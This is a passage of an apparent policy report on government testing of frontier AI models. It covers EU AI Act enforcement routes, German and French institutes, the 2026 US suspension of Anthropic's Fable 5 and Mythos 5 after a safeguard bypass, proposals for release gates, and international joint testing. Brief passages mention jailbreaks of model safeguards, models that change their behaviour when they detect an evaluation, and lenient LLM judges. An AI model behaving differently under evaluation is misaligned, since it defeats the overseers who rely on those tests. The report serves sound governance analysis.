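Article 75(1b), in the amended text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, requires national authorities to assist the AI Office, for instance during an inspection. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. It can also ask a national authority to investigate for it, and under Article 75a(5) the authority may appoint other people to carry out the investigation. The Federal Network Agency could therefore appoint an institute's engineers to examine a chatbot, and those engineers would be enforcing the law regardless of their institute's mandate.

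An authority making a request under Article 75(2a) has to name the provider or deployer, describe the facts and identify the rules that the company has allegedly broken. A test report would supply only some of this, because a dangerous ability isn't an infringement in itself. The authority also has to explain what the developer should have done differently. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request but can decline it if it gives reasons. Article 75a(2) allows the same authority to send a request without these formalities, but the AI Office then has no deadline to answer.

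Paragraph 2 of activeMind.legal's *Article 88* allows a market surveillance authority to ask the Commission to act on a model if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. Those tasks concern systems, so the typical case would be an authority that is investigating a recruitment tool and suspects that the fault is in the underlying model. For high-risk systems, paragraph 3 of *Article 75* is more useful. An authority that can't finish its investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This will rarely help before December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

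activeMind.legal's *Article 69* offers member states expert help for "enforcement activities". The July amendment lets the Commission charge them the same rate it pays the experts. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, the secretariat handles requests from member states as well as market surveillance authorities, so a ministry could perhaps ask on an institute's behalf. It would still need an enforcement purpose. An institute that only wanted advice on designing a biology test would not be entitled to the panel's help.

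An institute that isn't a designated authority therefore can't use any of these provisions in its own name, and it has no duty to assist the AI Office. It can still pass on information informally. *Recital 162* confirms that the AI Office may investigate model developers on its own initiative, so a phone call from a scientist could start an inquiry. The scientific panel can also hold a hearing with outsiders if three of its members ask for one, but the Commission publishes the conclusions, so a hearing is poorly suited to confidential information.

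### INESIA and DE-AISI

France and Germany both started from existing agencies. France's INESIA coordinates four: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Because INESIA has no legal personality, a developer presumably has to sign an access agreement with one of the members or with a ministry. An organisation with other responsibilities would then hold the developer's secrets.

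Some of those jobs are close to enforcement. *EU AI Act Implementation* describes a September 2025 French government draft that names 17 market surveillance authorities. The data protection authority would oversee 15 kinds of AI use and the consumer protection directorate 14, often jointly with others. Few of the 17 could recruit their own AI specialists, so the draft proposes a shared pool of experts from ANSSI and PEReN. These two bodies, which are among INESIA's four members, would then also work for the enforcers. The enterprise directorate, which co-leads INESIA, would represent France on the AI Board.

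This uses scarce staff efficiently, and a worrying result could reach an enforcer quickly and informally, which developers may like less. But INESIA has at least been open about the connection, since LNE lists support for regulation among its missions. The plan has moved slowly. The government dropped the designations from a bill in late 2025, and more than five months after the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025, France still had no formally designated authorities.

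Germany's institute, DE-AISI, has the opposite mandate. The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create it. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted it to test new models such as Claude Mythos quickly and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The institute opened in Berlin on 31 August, as dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Cities are now competing to host its larger second phase.

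Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a "think and do tank", not a regulator. But for now it consists of staff and expertise from two agencies that have enforcement powers. The federal cybersecurity office, which can enforce information-security law, handles cyber risks. The Federal Network Agency, which coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany, handles safety more broadly.

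A non-regulatory mandate limits what DE-AISI does, but it doesn't change its hosts' duties. Suppose the AI Office asks the Federal Network Agency to help it inspect a chatbot, and the agency's own safety team has already tested the chatbot's underlying model. Article 75(1b) requires the agency itself to assist. To withhold what the team learned, the agency would have to argue that this knowledge belongs to DE-AISI, which has no settled legal form. A written rule about who may see test results would make this argument much stronger, and the government should publish one before it asks developers for unreleased models.

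Public statements by DE-AISI's hosts can also affect whether developers lend it their models. In an October interview, Claudia Plattner, who heads the cybersecurity office, called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She may well be right, but her criticism could make developers more reluctant to cooperate.

The government could move the institute out of the two agencies in the second phase. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company that the federal government owns, like SPRIND, its agency for funding high-risk innovation. With the right legislation, such a company could pay specialists more than the civil service does and carry money over into the next year. It would also formally separate the testers from the enforcers. However, the government as sole shareholder could issue instructions and demand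 information, so a ministry could still obtain a developer's results and pass them on. The founding law would have to restrict this. In July the government told parliament that it couldn't yet give details of the long-term legal form.

### The dispute over separating research from enforcement

German industry wants model evaluation kept separate from enforcement. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (Pralle et al., 2026) proposes limiting the institute's mandate to research and reports to the government on what leading models can do. If a developer voluntarily showed DE-AISI an unreleased model and the Federal Network Agency learned of a weakness, the agency could use Article 88 to ask the Commission to act against the developer. A company that foresees this will not share its model. The paper suggests that DE-AISI should perhaps give the two agencies only general findings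 that don't identify a developer.

The legal risk seems smaller than this suggests. The agency would have to show that it needed the Commission's help for its own work on systems, and the Commission could still refuse. Once the model is on the EU market, the Commission can demand far more from the developer than DE-AISI is ever likely to see. By sharing early, the developer mainly risks getting sharper questions sooner. Still, its lawyers are likely to advise against sharing, because that would avoid even this risk.

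The British institute's early access to Claude Mythos fits the case for separation, because the institute has no enforcement role. But it also has unusually good staff and a large budget, and one example isn't enough to tell which of these persuaded developers to give it access. In its own paper, Bitkom attributes voluntary access to the institute's research reputation and to the benefit developers get from its skill. If that is correct, Germany should worry at least as much about hiring as about legal separation. Bitkom does ask for €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, with the money tied to recruiting top people.

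Bitkom also has an interest in the outcome, since its members include nearly all the large global technology companies. Its proposal would keep DE-AISI out of labour, consumer and data protection, where a critical report could cost those members money. This interest is no reason to dismiss the argument about access, which Pralle and colleagues also make on national security grounds.

Reporting only general findings protects the developer's confidentiality, but authorities can't act on such findings. For example, a finding that some current models can attack industrial control systems doesn't identify a provider, so nobody could use it for a request under Article 75(2a).

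Wählisch considers this the greater danger. He warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, DE-AISI could produce impressive research "that leads to zero changes". He asks which authority could demand a correction, when DE-AISI must involve the two agencies or the AI Office, and when the public should hear about a threat.

Findings can be useful even when they aren't referred to a regulator, so putting their value at zero is too pessimistic. A developer may fix a fault because a competent tester has found it, and the cybersecurity office can help companies defend themselves without any action against the developer. A duty to refer every serious finding would also confirm developers' fears. But Wählisch is right that it is a mistake not to say whether findings will be referred. Germany currently has the disadvantages of both designs, because developers can't rule out a referral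 and the public can't count on one.

A narrow rule would be better. For example, DE-AISI could refer a named model to the AI Office only if the result crosses a threshold DE-AISI set in advance and the developer knows about the problem but plans to release the model without an adequate fix. Companies could read the rule before signing. Some might still refuse, and no country has tried such a rule with these developers, so its effect on access is unknown. Wählisch's proposal to track results would put access at much less risk. The institute could publish how many of its evaluations led a company to change a model, without naming anyone.

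Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, disagree with Bitkom about what the institute should cover. Wählisch reports that they want it to address privacy, ethics and human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. DFKI researchers also worked with colleagues in Saarbrücken, Freiburg and Oxford on a detailed concept for a German institute. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, one of them, Kevin Baum, describes a "roof with interfaces" to developers, science, standards bodies and authorities, including the two agencies that now host DE-AISI.

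The division of powers supports the researchers' case for a wide remit more than is usually recognised. German authorities will enforce most of the rules on AI in recruitment once those rules apply, so the researchers could take a finding that a recruitment tool discriminates to a domestic authority, whereas the Act provides no such authority for findings about frontier models. The usual objection to a wide remit is that it duplicates other authorities' work and spreads a small staff too thinly.

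Even so, testing a recruitment tool for bias and testing a model's hacking skills require different people. Testing recruitment tools would also bring DE-AISI much closer to enforcement, which developers of frontier models would notice. Germany could instead give its market surveillance authorities a shared pool of experts, as France plans to do, and let DE-AISI concentrate on frontier models.

### A dangerous finding two weeks before release

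Suppose an American developer gives DE-AISI access to a new model under a confidential agreement. On 1 March the testers see it take over the kind of control software that German electricity companies use. The developer, which has signed the EU's code of practice, plans to release the model worldwide, including in the EU, on 15 March.

| Who | What DE-AISI may tell them | What they could do before 15 March | What they could do afterwards |
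|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Strengthen safeguards, limit access or postpone | Change or withdraw the model |
| Federal government | What the agreement allows | Help electricity companies prepare; ask the developer to wait | Continue both |
| Federal Network Agency | General findings, or more if the agreement allows | Very little under the AI Act | Ask the AI Office or the Commission to act |
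| AI Office | Named findings only if the agreement allows | Question the developer and prepare an evaluation | Evaluate the model, after which the Commission can seek restrictions |

DE-AISI should call the developer first, because the developer can change the release date that afternoon.

The institute would next inform the government. Bitkom wants it to report to the digital, interior and defence ministries, the Chancellery and the National Security Council, and a sensible agreement would list them as permitted recipients. If the agreement didn't mention them, there would be a dispute, but a developer should expect a federal agency to inform the ministries it answers to. Zinn (2026) describes the council as responsible for political coordination and the cybersecurity office as the technical hub. The office could use the fortnight to help electricity companies fix the weakness, without having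 to tell them which model had found it. The chancellor could ask the developer's chief executive for a delay but couldn't order one under the AI Act.

The Federal Network Agency could do almost nothing with the test result as an authority, even though its own staff may have run the test. Before the release on 15 March, there is no product on the German market for it to supervise. Afterwards, if the developer sells the model as its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises that product. Even if the agency could already make a case under Article 75(2a) on 1 March, the AI Office would have until 1 July, three and a half months after the release, to say whether it would act. An Article 88 request has no deadline, and the agency would struggle to show that it needed the Commission's help for its own tasks. It would have a stronger case if a German company later built the model into a product for running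 the grid.

The AI Office could do the most, but DE-AISI may not be free to share its test findings with the Office. Article 75(1b) wouldn't override the agreement, because the duty is in an article about AI systems and covers authorities that apply the Act, which DE-AISI, as a research institute, doesn't do. A DE-AISI scientist who also sat on the EU's scientific panel couldn't get around the agreement by proposing an alert, because it would also cover what they learned in the test.

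If the agreement did allow a warning, the AI Office could question the developer and arrange for experts at once, though it would probably have to wait until 15 March to evaluate the model. A short tip from DE-AISI about what to look for would be enough, because the Office would get its own access and could repeat the test, so it wouldn't need DE-AISI's confidential data as evidence.

The simplest solution is for the access agreement to require the developer to include any serious result from DE-AISI in the report it already owes the AI Office under the code of practice. The institute would then never report a partner to a regulator, and the AI Office would normally have the finding by 15 March. A developer that left it out would break its contract and give its regulator a misleading report.

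Germany might not want such a clause in every case. If the test exposed an unrepaired flaw in its electricity grid, the government could treat the details as a national secret. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Office might then know that the model scored well on hacking tests, but not that it could cut off Hamburg's electricity. To prevent this, the agreement could have the developer report the model's ability while Germany kept the particular weakness in the grid secret until the electricity companies had fixed it.

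## Who can delay or stop a release after a test

When a government institute finds something alarming in an unreleased model, the developer decides what to do about it. The British and American institutes can report the result and argue for a delay, but neither can order one. In June 2026, the US government used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. A government may therefore still stop a release without a law requiring its approval, and with less procedure than such a law would involve.

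### What government tests have changed so far

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a restricted launch. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the US government's first such request before a launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how far the government controlled the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. The Information quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

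CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to a single source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. The article does not quote him on what the changes were, so they may have fixed weaknesses that CAISI found or may have had little to do with its tests. The government's original request cited general security concerns. The case shows that the government can slow a launch by asking, but not that a test result was the reason.

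A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's models, and it wrote that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

The rival's models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and goes to selected organisations for defensive security work. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding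 requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The US government and the British institute both tried to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the testing at thousands of hours, including work by private testers and Anthropic's own staff. It reports the combined results of all the testers, stating that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market and that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. It doesn't specify how long the British institute spent, which narrower weaknesses it found or whether Anthropic fixed them in time. A developer that cites a government test this way gets credit for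 having been tested, while the public learns almost nothing about the institute's findings. Access agreements could prevent this by letting the institute publish its own short summary on launch day.

Institutes may have prompted many unannounced repairs. But none of these cases shows a developer postponing a launch because of an institute's finding.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

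The two sides disagree about what Amazon had found. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the comparisons are right, though, attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere during the suspension.

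It is unclear whether a government test played any part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). That answer does not establish that CAISI recommended the suspension. Anthropic reports that CAISI later praised the old safeguards, which is hard to explain if CAISI considered the bypass serious.

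In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, from both parties, had already asked which tests and evaluators informed the decision, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A testing law would normally settle such questions before anyone needed to use it.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the commerce secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

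### Whether export law allowed it

The Congressional Research Service describes the government as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" but doesn't examine the government's authority to do so. The best evidence of that authority is the letter itself, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. It was an "is informed" notice, by which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something that needed none before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such notices fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The notices take effect at once and, according to Kessler, don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application gets.

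Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both provisions cited in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter also covered citizens of every other country, and it included no explanation of which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process set out in the same section.

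A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country only if it is "released". Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, source code or design. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

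The rule on releases to foreigners expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on huge numbers of the original's answers, a process called distillation. But it would be odd for the possibility of copying to matter for models and not for ordinary software.

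Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, was more favourable to the government. He considered the legal framework plausible on its face because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument covers dangerous answers but not help with an essay, so the department would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He also pointed out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members doubted whether existing law covered it.

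A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, so a court may never rule on the question. The next developer to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply before disputing the order, as Anthropic did.

### What Britain is considering

Britain has had no comparable episode, and its ministers have wavered on legislation. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He added that the AI Security Institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

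The clause that ministers proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go further. Smith reads it as giving wide discretion to inspect and test, which would let ministers react quickly to an unforeseen danger. But developers need to know in advance which test results would lead to action against them, and they can't learn that from discretion alone.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee starts its November list of gaps in British law with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Access to models, independent checks of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop releases come later. This order is sensible because nobody can use a power to stop releases fairly until someone has decided how much risk is too much. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The case for a legal check is strongest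 for open-weight models, because published weights can't be withdrawn, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours.

The business secretary rejected compulsory tests in early December. As calls for regulation grow, this leaves the institute "treading a delicate path", a phrase Taylor (2026) used in October in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

If ministers change their minds again, they will have to define what a developer must submit, because the same model could pass as a chatbot and fail as an agent. eWeek notes that a test could cover the model alone, or an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

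### Bills in Congress and fuller designs

The Congressional Research Service describes two American proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Its title suggests it is aimed more at discrimination than at hacking or weapons. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would outline transparency and assessment frameworks, and security testing, for frontier models. As the service describes them, neither proposal sets a pass mark or gives an official the power to refuse a release. The developer still decides whether to release a model after a required evaluation, unless the law also attaches a consequence to a bad result.

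People outside Congress have proposed more complete schemes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes "release gate regulation" as the last of four phases, after governments have introduced training risk assessments, better security and data-centre audits. National institutes or other independent parties would test the model. If the results didn't show that it was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce the scheme by cutting off a company's supply of advanced chips, which would harm the company more than most fines would.

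Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something similar days before the letter reached his company. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" when a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

Other designs leave the final decision with the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that outsiders check how the NSA decides which models the June executive order covers. The independent assessors would be federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Developers design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims (Ziosi, *Trust but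 Verify*, 2026).

| Design | Who tests | Models covered | What counts as failing | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's release gate | Independent parties, such as national institutes | High-risk frontier models, selected mainly by training compute | The tests don't show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe | A regulator |
| Amodei's proposal | A third party | Frontier models | "Unacceptable risks" | The developer, unless the government blocks it |
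| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres, with agencies making the final designation | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Nothing; a high score only marks the model as covered | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with government checks | Frontier companies' models | No pass mark; developers must disclose their evidence | The developer |

The two schemes that include a veto are the least clear about what counts as failing a test. Their terms "acceptably safe" and "unacceptable" need numerical thresholds, or at least worked examples, before a company can plan around them or a court can review a refusal.

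### China's assessment before launch

Article 17 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, already requires a security assessment for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. They must also file their algorithms with the internet regulator or its local offices.

Unlike the Western proposals, the Chinese system has a published pass mark. TC260-003, a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls for a service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The document became the basis of a national standard in 2025.

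The test can use clear numbers because it mainly concerns what a chatbot says, including on politics. Those numbers are a poor measure of what the model can do, since a model could answer every question acceptably and still be very good at hacking. The measures also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, however powerful those models are.

Some Chinese experts now want tests of dangerous abilities as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends such tests before deployment for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. This is close to what the British institute has tried to do since 2024. The recommendation is for all countries, and the report finds that most of the 24 it assessed are weak at evaluation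 and verification.

### Delay and foreign competition

Opponents of a legal gate can point to what happened in June. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that these could help America's adversaries. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Customers abroad also learned that Washington could cut off access to a product they relied on. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

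Much of this damage came from how the government acted. It gave no warning, withdrew models that customers were already using and treated allies like adversaries. A scheduled test before launch would avoid all three. GPT-5.6's 13 days in preview are a better guide to the delay such a test would cause. That delay looks tolerable compared with the lead of the best closed models, which the British institute found were four to seven months ahead of two leading open-weight models. Two weeks can still matter to a company racing its rivals, and a three-month delay would do far more harm.

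The bigger worry for Britain is still that American developers would not release their models there if it made release conditional on passing a test. Such a rule would work better if other large markets adopted similar ones.

### Immature tests as grounds for a ban

The dispute over Fable also shows that failure is hard to define. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching. Anthropic made the same point about jailbreaks and wrote that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument serves Anthropic's interests but is probably right, since nobody has shown that a model can resist every attack.

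A workable standard would have to measure how serious a flaw is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work.

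Comparing a model's risks with those of existing tools is sensible for a single decision but risky as a permanent rule. Each release raises the baseline, so the next model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still look harmless. After ten such steps, the public could face a risk that no regulator would have accepted in one. A legal standard would also need some fixed limits, and the companies it would bind should not be the only ones to write it.

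Weak tests are a better argument against a permanent ban than against a short delay. A false alarm that holds a model back for two weeks does limited harm, and the developer can use the time to show that the result was wrong.

### What a pass would be worth

A regulator that must approve releases can also fail by approving a dangerous model. Fable went through thousands of hours of attacks before its launch, but the government had a report of a bypass within three days. If a regulator had formally approved the model on 8 June, the company could have cited the approval in its defence, and officials would have had a reason to play down the report.

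Better tests would reduce this problem but may not remove it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that some models now adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that greater transparency from the developer doesn't solve this. In medicine, Rost rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration as strong. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, but most of these are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI. The agency can also order recalls and withdraw an authorisation. A body that controls the release of general-purpose models would need the same power to reopen a case after a model passes.

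### When a developer wants to refuse

Supporters of a legal power to block releases reply that a voluntary system fails in the most important cases, because the developer with the most worrying model has the most reason to refuse testing. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

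His answer weakens the case for leaving things as they are, because developers already face a possible veto with no published standard, no independent assessor and no clear way to appeal. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" that the administration had. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be left with only one-off private directives.

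Such directives also invite suspicion of favouritism. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the suspension. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The government's concern may still have been sincere, but nobody outside it could check. A statute would at least make officials state a reason that a court could compare with their treatment of other companies, though it wouldn't make them impartial.

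### Between a voluntary test and a veto

A duty to notify would be the smallest step. Developers would have to tell a named authority, some weeks ahead, that they planned to release a model above a certain level of capability. EU law already has a version of this. Under the American framework, nothing happens unless the developer asks. Notification would change that and would cost companies very little. It would also give institutes time to prepare, but not access to the model.

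Mandatory testing without a veto would go further. Every developer of a covered model would have to submit it for testing, and the institute would publish a short result, but the company would remain free to release the model. Institutes could then criticise a model without fear of losing access to the developer's next one. A company that ignored a bad result would have to justify the release to customers, insurers and perhaps a judge. This wouldn't stop a reckless developer, and some developers may share less with institutes than they do now. But it fits the present state of the science, because institutes can publish a result with its margin of error instead of having to turn it into a yes-or-no decision on release.

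Governments could give an authority the power to hold a release for a fixed period, say 30 days, if a test result crossed a threshold set in advance. The authority would have to give the developer its evidence, run the same test on models already on sale and let a court review the decision. Under these rules, it would have had to try Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in June before ordering a withdrawal. A short hold is probably enough for models that stay on the developer's computers, since the authority can still act after the launch if new evidence appears. For open-weight models, the hold needs to last until the developer has dealt with the finding.

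Britain could start by making testing compulsory without a power to block releases, since developers would have much less reason to keep their models out of the country than they would under a veto.

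## Sharing access and results between countries

A few companies, most of them American, build the leading models, but people use those models almost everywhere. Governments can't all test each one before its launch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the main forum for national evaluation bodies, has ten members. A standard round of tests takes the British institute one to two weeks, so if all ten members ran one in turn, testing would take ten to twenty weeks. Parallel tests would be quicker, but the developer would have to support ten teams at once, and ten organisations would have access to a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Skilled testers are also scarce. Most countries will therefore have to rely on tests done by others before a release, or go without test results.

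If countries rely on a single test and the tester sets the model up badly, they all inherit the mistake. A second laboratory could catch many such errors by repeating even part of the work.

Countries can cooperate in three ways:

- **Joint testing.** Two or more bodies test the same model and compare their methods and results, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Each body usually needs access to the model.
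- **Sharing results.** One body tests the model and tells the others what it found. The others don't need access, but the tester may need the developer's permission to pass on the findings, and each government decides for itself how far to trust them.
- **Formal recognition.** A country's law treats a foreign body's result as equal to one from its own. No country appears to do this for tests of dangerous abilities in general-purpose models.

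### The international network

According to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the network began in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to agree on what information to share and on standards, especially for the safety frameworks that developers had promised to publish. The network has since concentrated on test methods.

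The United States led the network only briefly. According to Korea AISI, the chair was undecided from the Paris summit of February 2025 until July, after the change of administration in Washington. In December 2025 members confirmed the network's present name, which drops the word "safety", and Britain became coordinator, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The United States is still a member but is not listed as a participant in either of the two joint exercises of 2025.

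| Joint exercise | Models | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A Llama 3 model | Ran the tests on two platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Wrote 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages; ran over 130,000 cyber prompts and 40 cyber tasks for agents |
| July 2025 | Several anonymised models | Tested agents for data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and for hacking skills |

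The exercises were mainly about how to test models. NIST presents the lessons of the first as findings about method rather than the model. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) gives the number of prompts and tasks.

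UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise in the most detail. In the part Singapore led, two models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks, with access to about 1,200 software tools. They behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas models in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had reached about 99%. The models and topics differed between the exercises, so the drop isn't a precise measurement, but it suggests that a government shouldn't infer from a foreign report on a chatbot that the same model is safe as an agent.

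Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people who spoke each language checked the verdicts. The judges disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. If both judges mark the same cases pass or fail, they could disagree with each other on anywhere from about 5% to 51% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap. Institutes that exchange scores but use different judges could therefore report very different safety rates for identical behaviour.

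Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the office's role. Taking part gave a regulator direct experience of running such tests alongside institutes that have no enforcement powers. All three began with the same settings on two public benchmarks, allowing ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied the settings. One model did worse as the randomness of its output increased, while the other's performance hardly changed. Faults in the test machines affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, and may have caused some of those failures.

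Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in the British institute's test. A limit that is more than enough for today's models may be too low for the next ones, so members can't set one token limit permanently.

The hacking tests and the first two exercises used open-weight models, which members could test without the developer's consent. Institutes therefore got practice in comparing methods, but not in arranging for several governments to access the same unreleased model.

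### What members agreed on in 2026

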